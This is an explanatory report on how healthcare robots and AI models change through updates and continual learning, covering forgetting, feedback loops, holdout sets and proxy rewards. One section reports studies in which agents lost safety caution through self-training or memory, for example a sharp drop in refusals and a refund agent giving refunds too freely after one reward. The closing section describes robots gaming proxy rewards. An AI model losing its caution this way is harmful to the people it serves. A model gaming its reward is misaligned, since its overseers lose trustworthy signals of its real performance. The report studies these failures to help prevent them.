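A language model that the robot uses over the internet is the hardest part to control, because it belongs to another company. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that suppliers periodically release new versions, which can change a medical product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's code. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, took a radiology examination twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions, though some of the difference may be due to chance.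 A robot maker can avoid unannounced changes by running its own copy of a model. If it rents one, it needs a contract that fixes the version and requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it.

Ordinary software updates can cause problems too. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* reports that one of the clinic's algorithms broke when a vendor's minor update changed the format of some results.

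Calibration is a special case because a number may have to change to keep the robot's behaviour the same. Suppose the arm robot's position sensor slips by 1 centimetre. With k at 2 newtons per centimetre, an arm that is 3 centimetres behind registers as 4 centimetres behind and gets 8 newtons of help instead of 6. Technicians should correct the sensor, so the maker should freeze the calibration procedure and the range of permitted corrections, but let the correction itself vary.

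### Does "locked or adaptive" ask the wrong question?

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) used "update problem" to mean the choice between authorising only the version a regulator has examined and allowing an algorithm to adapt. They argued that this choice does not address the central risks, which are drift and instability (treating similar patients very differently). A locked model can suffer from both. They wanted regulators to focus on continuous monitoring and rely less on advance plans for changing the algorithm.

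Later work supports the worry that a regulator may authorise a locked device and then fail to notice its decline. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 US reports of problems with AI devices. The reporting system collects individual malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and has no way to record drift. A model that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease when only 30 are ill is badly wrong, but no single report would reveal this, because one healthy patient with an 80% prediction is not evidence of a malfunction.

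The best argument for freezing the robot is that a decline from a tested starting point is easier to manage than an untested change. If a frozen robot gets worse, engineers can rule out changes to its weights and look for a cause in the patients, the equipment or the clinic. If the robot has been learning, they also have to work out how much of the decline comes from its own changes. Small changes can also add up, a risk that *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) identifies from interviews with a device maker and a UK regulator. A model that is never updated can sometimes outperform one that learned from data distorted by its own use.

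This reply depends on someone monitoring the model. Kopanitsa found that decline was gradual, which gives a hospital time to act if it measures calibration or uses drift alarms. A supplier's overnight update gives no such warning. Locking a model doesn't make it safe, as Babic and colleagues rightly say, but it removes one source of change, which makes the results of the monitoring they recommend easier to interpret.

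### Freezing between tested versions

Versioned updating is a compromise between freezing the robot and letting it learn continuously. Its drawback is that patients keep using the old version while the maker prepares and tests the next one. Williams and colleagues estimated the effect of this delay on their bed predictions by varying how often the simulation retrained the model.

| Time between retrainings | Average daily error, in beds |
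|---|---|
| One week | 2.57 |
| One month | 2.73 |
| Two months | 2.88 |
| Three months | 3.69 |
| Six months | 3.53 |
| One year | 4.08 |
| Three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was statistically indistinguishable from weekly retraining, so this hospital lost almost no accuracy by waiting a month. A few very bad weeks probably made the three-month figure worse than the six-month one, since the three-month median error was slightly lower.

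A robot maker would face longer delays than the simulation, which used each retrained model immediately, without allowing time for approval. Suppose it takes three months to learn whether a patient's arm has recovered and another month to retrain and test the robot, and the maker releases a new version every three months. Just before each release, the newest sessions used to train the current version will be seven months old.

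Regulation can lengthen the wait for an update. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* describes reapplying for approval of a significant improvement as a lengthy process. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, suggest that makers may avoid proposing updates partly because doing so signals a fault in the product already on sale.

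Seven months would be far too long for the muscle and brain signals that drift within hours or weeks. A maker could handle this by letting different parts of the robot change at different speeds. Technicians could recalibrate the arm robot's sensors every morning by a fixed procedure, while its network stayed frozen until the next tested version was ready.

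## What can a robot lose when it learns something new?

Training a robot on new skills can make it lose old ones, because they share the same parameters. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. The robot can also become less careful. For example, it may stop refusing dangerous requests.

### Two patients and one number

Suppose the arm robot holds up a weak arm with a constant force, and this force is its only parameter. Patient A needs 10 newtons, and the robot has learned to give that. Then A goes on holiday, and the robot trains only on patient B, who needs 30. Each update closes a fifth of the gap between the current setting and 30, so the setting goes from 10 to 14, then 17.2, then about 19.8. After n updates it is 30 − 20 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 27.9 after ten. If A comes back at that point, the robot pushes with almost 18 newtons too much.

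Each update worked correctly and improved the robot's treatment of B. The training data contained nothing from A, so training could not account for any effect on A's treatment.

Mixing A's old data into every update is not enough if the model has only one setting. The setting would settle at 20 newtons, the average for the two patients, which is 10 too much for A and 10 too little for B. The model also has to tell the patients apart. It could do this with two parameters, using force = b + c × z, where z is 0 for A and 1 for B. Then b = 10 and c = 20 gives each patient the right support.

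Even this better model forgets what A needs if it trains on B alone. Suppose it starts with b = 10 and c = 0. B's data don't show which of the two numbers is wrong, so ordinary training raises both equally, towards b = 20 and c = 10. B then gets the required 30 newtons, but A gets 20 instead of 10. Only A's data can push b back down. A neural network has the same problem on a larger scale, because most of its weights affect how it treats every patient.

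Learning more slowly keeps the setting closer to what A needs but further from what B needs. If each update closes only a twentieth of the gap, the single setting reaches about 18 after ten updates, which is 8 newtons too much for A and 12 too little for B. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old skills (stability) and being able to learn new ones (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma. A separate number for each patient avoids the dilemma, but then nothing the robot learns from A helps it with B.

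Guan and colleagues point out that forgetting can also harm future patients who resemble the earlier ones, and that a clinical model may lose its ability to handle rare conditions or whole subgroups of patients. Average performance on this month's patients would barely show these losses, so testers also need to measure how much of the earlier skill each version retains.

### The opposite failure

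A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained an image network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a very simple model.

A robot that has lost some of its ability to adapt would still treat its old patients well but adjust poorly to new ones. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) note in *Simple Recipe Works* that the usual protections against forgetting often reduce this ability because they work by restricting change. Restarting each training round from the original model, as Physical Intelligence does with RECAP, should avoid gradual loss, but the maker then has to keep enough old data to teach the robot everything again.

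### How much do robot policies forget?

The clearest measurements on real machines come from Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* Starting from a large pretrained policy, they used human demonstrations to teach a robot arm five tasks. The table shows its scores out of 100, with credit for partly finished attempts. For the last two columns, the researchers trained a single policy on the tasks in the order shown and tested it after the fifth.

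| Task | A separate policy for each task | One after another | One after another, with old data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Press a button | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Fold a towel | 52.0 | 32.0 | 96.0 |
| Push a box | 85.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

When the robot trained without old data, it did well only on the task it had just learned. Adding old data let it beat a policy that averaged 82.6 after training on all five tasks at once for the same number of steps.

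A skill can also disappear piece by piece. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) describes a robot that learned to make a steak sandwich in four steps. After learning one more task, it left out the steak and handled only the bread. Two tasks later it dropped the bread beside the plate, and after one more it completed none of the steps. A rehabilitation robot that lost part of an exercise in this way might still appear to work.

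Simulated robots sometimes forget much less. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two large pretrained policies with small ones trained from scratch, using LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. When the researchers kept 20% of the old data, the large policies lost almost nothing on average, while the small ones' success rates fell by 13 to 25 percentage points. When they kept none, the large policies' success rates fell by 56 to 76 points.

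Much of the lost skill was recoverable. When one of the large policies was retrained on an old task, it regained its best performance in 6% to 10% of the original training steps, whereas a small policy needed between a third of the original number and nearly twice as many. Retraining would help an engineer who noticed the loss and still had the full data for the old task, but not a patient who came in before anyone noticed.

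Hu and colleagues saw very little forgetting even though they kept no old data. They trained large policies by reinforcement learning and changed only a small added part of the network. Performance on old tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points on average. Changing any of these three choices increased forgetting. On one set of tasks, switching from reinforcement learning to demonstrations raised the loss to 79 points, and training all the weights raised it to 41. A much smaller network also forgot more, and its final average success rate was only 13%.

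Reinforcement learning probably helps because the policy tries actions it is already fairly likely to choose and strengthens those that work, whereas a demonstration may show an action it would almost never have chosen. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how far training had moved a model's behaviour on the new task from its original behaviour. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in language models. When they gave the small network training examples chosen to keep it as close as possible to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that a healthcare robot could get the same benefit from well-chosen demonstrations, without trial and error on patients. However, their only robot experiment used a simulated arm that learned to pick up a can.

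In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute that reinforcement learning solves the problem of forgetting. They took models that answer questions about images and trained them on five recent tasks in turn, one of them medical. With the best standard reinforcement learning method, a mid-sized model's average score across the tasks fell from 70%, measured just after it learned each one, to 56% at the end of the series. They argue that earlier experiments used older material that the models had probably seen in pretraining, and that behaviour on the new task predicts forgetting only if the old tasks are similar. Zhu and colleagues make much the same complaint about LIBERO.

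These results are consistent if a policy forgets little when the new task resembles what it already knows. The next stroke patient usually resembles the last one, but a child or someone with severe muscle spasms may not. The successful method also needs a lot of practice. Hu and colleagues mention 50,000 simulated attempts. The arm robot would take ten years to hold that many sessions, although each session contains many reaches.

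### Keeping the old data

The most reliable remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. Zhu and colleagues drew about one training batch in five from old recordings. When they drew only one in twenty, the robot's scores on old tasks fell by 21 points on average. When they drew half, its scores on old tasks improved, but it learned new tasks less well.

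The store of recordings can be small. While learning its fifth task, the robot replayed 25 of the 500 recordings from each earlier task. The smallest store, which held one recording per task by the researchers' formula, still limited the average loss to about 9 points.

The contents of the store also matter. In a longer series of alternating one-armed and two-armed tasks, training on one arm damaged the robot's two-armed skills because the updates suppressed the idle arm's movements. The researchers had to replay more data overall, and twice as much from two-armed tasks as from one-armed ones. A clinic's robot might similarly need extra examples of its rarest or most complicated patients.

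Zhu and colleagues also found that the way software rescales a robot's movements can cause problems. Software usually fits the movements to a standard range before training, and if the scale changes between tasks, the same output from the network produces a different movement. Keeping one scale throughout worked best. A maker could therefore damage an old skill through a seemingly routine data-processing step.

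For a healthcare robot, the old recordings are patient records, which a clinic may have to delete. One alternative to keeping them is *generative replay*, in which a model produces imitations of old training examples. *RIFAR* (2026) describes this as a way to rely less on stored demonstrations. In the sandwich experiment, a robot trained this way still completed its first task after learning four more, though on some attempts it let a fried egg slip or dropped the cheese too near the edge of the bread. Replaying real recordings led to the same mistakes. A model that can imitate patient recordings may reveal something about the patients, so generative replay probably reduces the privacy problem without removing it.

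### Protecting the old weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* is another remedy, and it needs no old records after the first round of training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. The penalty is λ × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the overall strength.

With a single weight, this method can only find a compromise between A's 10 newtons and B's 30. If the robot minimises (s − 30)² + λ(s − 10)², its support setting s ends at 20 newtons when λ is 1 and at 15 when λ is 3. A large network may be able to learn B's needs by changing weights that hardly affect its support for A.

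The penalty has given disappointing results for robots. In the LIBERO comparison, it cut one large policy's loss on a set of tasks from 70 points to 61 and did not help the other. Hu and colleagues found that it slowed new learning, and the final success rate on one set of tasks was 66% with the penalty and 81% without it. Luo and colleagues did better by protecting the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. Their model finished at 67% instead of 56%, while protecting randomly chosen weights barely helped. Nobody has yet shown that this method works on a robot.

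Developers can also freeze the original network and train a small addition to it. The usual method, LoRA, adds the product of two thin tables, B × A, to a large table of weights, W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights, but an addition of rank 8, in which B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, requires training only 16,000.

A robot with a frozen base can still change how it does old tasks, because the addition applies to them too. Suppose the arm robot has a frozen base of 10 newtons and learns an addition of 20 for patient B. Patient A will also get 30 newtons unless somebody switches the addition off. The policy that lost 79 points in Hu and colleagues' experiment had a frozen base. When they gave each task its own addition, the policy forgot nothing, but skills learned on one task no longer helped with another. A clinic using this method would also need a reliable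 way to choose the right addition for each patient.

### When a model loses its caution

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later learning can weaken this trained behaviour. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists accidental unlearning of safety training among the risks of continual learning.

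*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this on software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks. All the models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems became less safe, even though their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An extra round of safety training on one model recovered only part of the loss.

Memory had a similar effect without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent write down strategies from its past work and consult them later. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised the rate to only 66.9%.

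In a medical example, an agent received invented records in which reassurance had earned good feedback. When a user reported having been shot, the agent offered comfort and suggested deep breathing. An agent's behavior can also change suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and soon began to give refunds too freely.

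In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in a simulated home, a setting closer to a robot's. They gave the models memories of harmless household tasks, then asked them to do hazardous things. Without the memories, the models carried out 16% to 30% of the hazardous instructions. With them, the range was 21% to 39%, and the rate rose for every model. Adding the same amount of other text had little effect, so the content of the memories was responsible. The memories recorded how to complete a task but rarely when not to do it. Memories of refusals made the models safer, but also made them refuse harmless requests.

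Some of this increase probably reflects greater competence rather than less caution. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped the agent put its answer in the right format. In those cases, the agent may have seemed safe before only because it got the format wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

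### Does this carry over to robots?

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots avoid dangerous tasks out of caution or only because they lack the skill. It paired requests that need the same movement but differ in danger, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. A real robot arm trained only on safe tasks completed 46.0% of the safe requests and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. These tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous objects and a soft mannequin for the baby. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut the hazardous figure to 0.4% and left the safe one about the same. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs whose two requests looked or sounded alike.

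Chen and colleagues showed that a skill can spread to dangerous uses, but not that a refusal can disappear, since they did not show that the arm had ever refused such requests. Even before it learns anything new, a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may not refuse them when it controls a robot's movements. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model refused 78.0% of harmful requests when it answered in words but only 9.7% when it had to mark a place in an image, which is closer to what a robot does.

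Training only a small addition doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), researchers deliberately trained on harmful examples, and larger additions did more damage to safety. Tests that used only text found much less of this damage than tests with images, so a maker that checks a robot's safety by chatting with it could miss most of it.

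No physical robot in these experiments started out refusing hazardous requests and then stopped refusing them after further learning. The evidence for this risk is strongest for robots like Kim, which converse through a language model and consult a growing memory. The risk is plausible but less certain for robots that use a vision-language-action model to control their movements.

The arm robot may have learned to ease off when a muscle goes into spasm. If few of its recent patients have had spasms, the next round of training will do little to preserve that skill. The maker should keep recordings of spasms in the replay store for as long as it is allowed to, and put the final limit on force outside the network, where training can't change it.

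## What happens when a robot learns from outcomes it helped to cause?

A robot can learn something false from its old recordings even if it keeps all of them. Once it is in service, its actions affect its patients' outcomes, and the next version trains on those outcomes.

This feedback loop starts when the system predicts what will happen to a patient. Staff, or the robot itself, change the patient's care because of the prediction, and the new care changes the outcome. The clinic records that outcome with the patient's original signs. The next version then learns to predict the same outcome for everyone with those signs, because its training doesn't account for the care in between.

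The studies that examine this loop are about hospital prediction software. Most are simulations or mathematics, and none involved a robot.

### How a correct record can mislead

In a *self-fulfilling* loop, the system's error leads to outcomes that seem to confirm it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After five years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now gives similar patients a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved enough during those years to save some of them, but the hospital has no records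 that would show it.

In a *self-negating* loop, a model's warning leads people to prevent the harm it predicted. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within the next six hours. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The record then shows alarming signs followed by no harm. Retraining on many such records lowers the model's estimate of risk for the next patient with those signs, who may then not get the treatment.

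*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a real risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which cuts their risk to about 63% of its untreated level. If every woman in a group with a 10% risk took aspirin, about 6.3% would develop the condition, and a score refitted to the records would give 6.3% as their risk without aspirin.

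*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that learning can suffer even when a prediction doesn't change the outcome. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, and the patient would have died even with treatment. The prediction was right, but nobody can find that out, because a patient who could have survived with treatment would also have died without it.

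### Two simulations of intensive care

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop on 31,269 intensive-care records from one hospital. About 10% of the patients had died. The researchers assumed that when the model predicted death, doctors switched the patient from treatment to comfort care. If that patient had survived, the researchers changed the record to a death. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process year by year.

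Without the feedback loop, a model retrained every year did much better than one trained once on data up to 1997, but with the loop, the retrained model did worse.

The choice of records for each update also mattered. False alarms rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch. Full retraining on the past year alone was also among the worst methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it for this hospital's data because it adapted fastest to a new records system. Updates that included the original training data did best, probably because no prediction had affected those records. A maker that trains on recent patients to keep up with drift may therefore worsen a feedback loop.

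In one test, false alarms kept rising while the AUC (also called AUROC), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed flat. Suppose a model gives three patients risks of 10%, 30% and 60%, and after retraining gives them 35%, 55% and 85%. The AUC is unchanged because the patients are still in the same order, but an alarm set to sound at 50% now sounds for two patients instead of one.

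Adam and colleagues reset the alarm threshold after every update to hold false alarms at 20%. The real rate rose anyway, because they had to set the threshold partly with altered records, in which some false alarms counted as correct predictions of death. The rate generally rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed only some of the predictions.

They call their simulation a worst-case analysis. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, consider such earlier work unrealistic because it assumes that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. Their own simulation, which used records from about 130,000 patients in two hospital systems, mainly examines what happens when correct predictions lead to successful treatment. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period and simulated its use in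 the next. In the mildest case, they assumed that 5% of the correct warnings of death led staff to save the patient, and they changed those records from death to survival.

After one retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which means that false alarms rose from 56 to 73 for every 100 patients who would survive. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining.

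The successful warnings caused only part of this decline. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, and recorded those patients as deaths. The model was set to catch 90% of deaths, so if 100 of 1,000 patients die, it flags 90 of them, and a 5% success rate changes four or five records. The model also rates about 400 of the 900 survivors as safe, and 1% neglect changes four of their records. Neglect could therefore account for nearly half of the altered records. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms the model even without neglect, but their main figures combine the two effects.

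I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary of the published version, reports that retraining the model once reduced its specificity by 9% to 39%. The fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a 39% loss, the top of that range.

A system that improves outcomes can also distort the data that another system learns from. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped staff prevent kidney injuries and some of the deaths that would have followed. They then trained a new model on the later records to predict death. When 5% of the kidney warnings worked, the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. A rehabilitation robot might similarly learn from recoveries that another machine in the clinic had helped to cause.

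### Better accuracy, worse care

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a harmful loop doesn't always reduce a model's accuracy. In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to everybody with a certain late-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating the patients whose predicted survival is poor. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

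Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients of each type:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model scores better because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. In numerical experiments that didn't assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1.

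Good calibration, meaning that predicted risks match actual ones, doesn't solve the problem. The same paper also proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a clinic starts to use it, it has made no difference to outcomes. It either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment had no effect. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated, as the blood-pressure model would when staff act on its warnings.

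The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature, an old policy that treated everybody or nobody, and no retraining. But they show that a clinic can't judge a system by its accuracy alone and also has to check whether patients do better. An unexpected rise in accuracy after launch also deserves investigation. Adam and colleagues suggest testing whether the model predicts a larger share of the recorded deaths than it did before launch.

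### Does repeated retraining settle down?

Older theory showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable answer if the model has only a small influence on outcomes. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends this to models with a large influence. It assumes that part of the outcome, called the stable signal, does not depend on the model.

In the simplest version, the average outcome is s + βf, where s is the stable signal, f is the model's current prediction and β is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Retraining makes this average the next prediction. If s is 10, β is 0.5 and the first prediction is 30, the next two are 25 and 22.5, and the predictions eventually settle at 20. If β is 1.2 instead, the next two are 46 and 65.2, and the predictions grow without limit.

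Hardt shows that developers can stop this growth by penalising large predictions during training. With a penalty of strength δ, the next prediction is (s + βf)/(1 + δ). If β is 1.2 and δ is 1.4, the predictions fall from 30 to about 19 and then 14, and settle near 8.3.

Neither 20 nor 8.3 equals the stable signal of 10. If the model influences all patients equally, retraining still puts them in the right order, and a patient with twice the signal ends up with twice the prediction. The right order is enough to rank videos, but a robot needs the actual value to choose a force in newtons. If the model influences some patients more than others, even the order can be wrong. With no penalty, a patient with s = 10 and β = 0.8 ends up with a prediction of 50, while a patient with s = 20 and β = 0.5 ends up with 40.

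Developers may be able to estimate β and the stable signal from successive versions. In the series 30, 25, 22.5, the second change is half the first, so β is 0.5 and the stable signal is 25 − 0.5 × 30 = 10. This method fails if the patients or the clinic are also changing, as they usually are.

A settled prediction can also lead to the wrong treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score may settle at about 30%. The patient then gets mild treatment and has an actual risk of 30%. The score looks perfectly accurate, even though full treatment would have cut the risk to 10%.

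### What the arm robot never tries

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of this field, describes a lender whose future training data include only the loans it approved, so it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. A robot that chooses a patient's exercises has the same problem, because it doesn't see how the patient would have responded to the exercises it didn't choose. Doctors sometimes treat patients against a model's advice, and those cases provide a check on the model. A robot that nobody overrules always follows its own predictions, so it lacks this check.

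The arm robot can illustrate this, though the example is hypothetical and its numbers are invented. Suppose the robot predicts whether a patient will be able to reach overhead again within three months. It sets high targets if the predicted chance is at least 50%, and low targets otherwise. Among patients with a weak grip, 60% would recover overhead reach if they practised with high targets, and 20% with low ones.

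The original training data include only ten patients with a weak grip. All ten practised with high targets, and by bad luck only four recovered, which would happen about one time in six. The robot therefore predicts a 40% chance of recovery for such patients and gives the next 100 low targets. Twenty of them recover. Retraining on all 110 records, with 24 recoveries, lowers the prediction to 22%, and retraining on only the newest 100 lowers it to 20%.

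The new prediction matches what happens to these patients, so the robot passes a calibration check. But 40 people who could have learned to reach overhead again still cannot. Data from more patients won't correct the error, because none of them practises with high targets. If many clinics share the policy, no clinic will have data that contradicts the prediction.

The opposite mistake would correct itself, because a robot that overestimated a group would give them high targets, record their failures and lower its prediction. A robot that learns this way therefore tends to correct targets that are too high, but not those that are too low. Its help may also affect how hard patients try, which could create another feedback loop.

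The same robot can also underestimate a danger because it has been preventing it. Suppose a certain tremor comes before a muscle spasm, and pushing through it at full force injures 10 patients in 100. The first version halves the force when it detects the tremor, and injuries fall to 1 in 100. A later version that trains only on tremors and injuries in recent sessions would estimate the risk at 1%. If the robot eases off only when the risk is above 5%, it would return to full force and injure 10 in 100 again. The next version would learn to ease off again, but only because of those injuries.

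A robot can log exactly what it did, whereas hospital software often can't tell whether a doctor acted on its warning. Developers can use the robot's log to train it to predict the outcome of each possible action. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach, called *prediction under intervention*, for hospital models. In the overhead example, the robot would compare the 40% recovery rate for high targets, taken from the original ten records, to the 20% rate for low targets, and choose high targets. But it can compare only exercises it has records of. The comparison would also be unfair if therapists had chosen the low targets because those patients were in worse shape and the log didn't show this.

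### Marking or dropping the affected records

Vaid and colleagues tested two repairs on their simulated hospital records. The first gave the model an extra input marking patients whose care had changed because of a prediction. The second left those patients out of the training data. When they retrained the same model, these repairs mostly restored one measure of accuracy but not the lost specificity. Models relied too heavily on the mark and did worse on new patients. Leaving patients out removed many of those at high risk, who were already scarce in the data.

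Both repairs require a record of which predictions staff acted on. Without one, a hospital might have to discard the data of every patient for whom the model raised an alarm. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving the affected outcomes less weight instead of discarding them, but acknowledges that this also leaves the system with less to learn from.

Adam and colleagues had more success dropping records. Leaving out every new patient whom the model had predicted would die worked almost as well as removing exactly the false records, which gave the best possible result. Dropping a random selection of recorded deaths worked nearly as well. Dropping the deaths the model had been least sure about did worse than the random selection. Leaving out all the predicted deaths also improved the AUC without a feedback loop, so part of the benefit may be specific to these data.

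These repairs would be hard to use on the arm robot, because it influences every session. Dropping the affected records would leave the maker with nothing to train on. Marking them is useful only if the mark records what the robot did, as the action log does.

### Keeping a comparison group

Another remedy is to keep some patients outside the system's influence and train the next version on their records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call these patients a *holdout set*. The clinic has to choose them in advance, preferably at random. It can't instead use patients who got a high score but no treatment, because a doctor may have had a good reason not to treat them, such as that they looked healthier than their score suggested.

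The group's members lose the benefit of the score, but if the group is too small, the next score will be inaccurate for everybody else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total harm as k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n). Here N is the size of the whole population, n is the size of the group, k₁ is the average harm per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm per person with a score trained on n people.

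For pre-eclampsia, they imagined a population with 400,000 pregnancies in five years. Using published figures and artificial data, they estimated that the best group would have about 10,300 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave a group of about 13,300 women with almost the same number of expected cases, so the exact size matters little within that range.

In a smaller population, a larger share of patients has to be in the comparison group. Under the usual assumption about how prediction error shrinks with more data, the best size for that group grows with the square root of the population. For 100,000 pregnancies, it would be about 5,100, or 5%. A single rehabilitation clinic would probably have to pool its comparison patients with those of other clinics.

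Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give another reason to think that a modest supply of unaffected data can help. They proved a limit on how far bias can grow when a model retrains on a mixture of human labels and its own outputs. The total added bias is at most twice the error from one round of training if people supply half of the new data, and at most ten times that error if they supply a tenth. Their experiments used images and text, and they assumed that the model doesn't change the inputs it receives, which is unlikely to be true in a clinic.

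*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses consent, honesty with patients and *equipoise* (genuine uncertainty about which option is better). The arm robot's comparison patients could still receive therapy, with a therapist choosing their exercises and the robot supplying the force. This would be easy to justify while nobody knew whether the robot or the therapist chose better, but harder once a trial had shown that the robot did.

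Therapists may also start to copy the robot's choices, and the comparison group is then no longer independent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that separate staff could treat the two groups. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers assign whole clinics or teams at random to work with or without the system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this design the best way to find out whether a prediction model helps patients. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such a trial can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

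### Leaving some choices to chance

A maker could also let the robot choose some exercises at random. Adam and colleagues reject random decisions for hospital predictions, because doctors would lose trust in a model that gave different answers for two similar patients. This objection seems weaker for exercises, because therapists already vary them.

In the overhead example, suppose the robot randomly picks 20 of the next 100 patients with a weak grip and gives them high targets. About 12 of the 20 would recover, compared with 16 of the other 80. The difference would be large enough for the next version to learn from, and about eight more people would recover than otherwise. If high targets had been useless, the same 20 people would have spent three months on the wrong exercise.

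A random movement could injure somebody, so the robot should pick only from exercises that a therapist has approved for that patient. Random choice is also a slow way to learn about rare harms. To tell an injury rate of 2% from one of 1%, researchers would normally want about 2,300 patients in each group.

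## Can a robot learn the wrong goal from its patients?

A robot can learn the wrong goal if its developers reward something that is easy to measure but only loosely connected to the patient's health. They often have little choice, because the result that matters comes too late to use as a reward. After each session, an arm-rehabilitation robot can record how smoothly the arm moved, how many targets the patient reached and whether the patient complained, but nobody will know for months whether the patient can lift a saucepan again.

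A *proxy reward* is a measurable signal that stands in for the real goal. Smooth movement is a reasonable proxy for recovery, since people usually move more smoothly as they recover. But the robot can also produce smooth movement by moving the patient's arm for them, and reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior that raises the reward. Similarly, a robot could raise comfort by making the exercises easier, or compliance by asking patients to do less.

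In the feedback loops described above, the records were misleading about the effects of the robot's actions, but a proxy reward can do harm even when every record is accurate.

### How a helpful robot takes over

The best-studied case comes from stroke rehabilitation. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines *slacking* as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when movement errors are small. It isn't laziness, and healthy people do it too.

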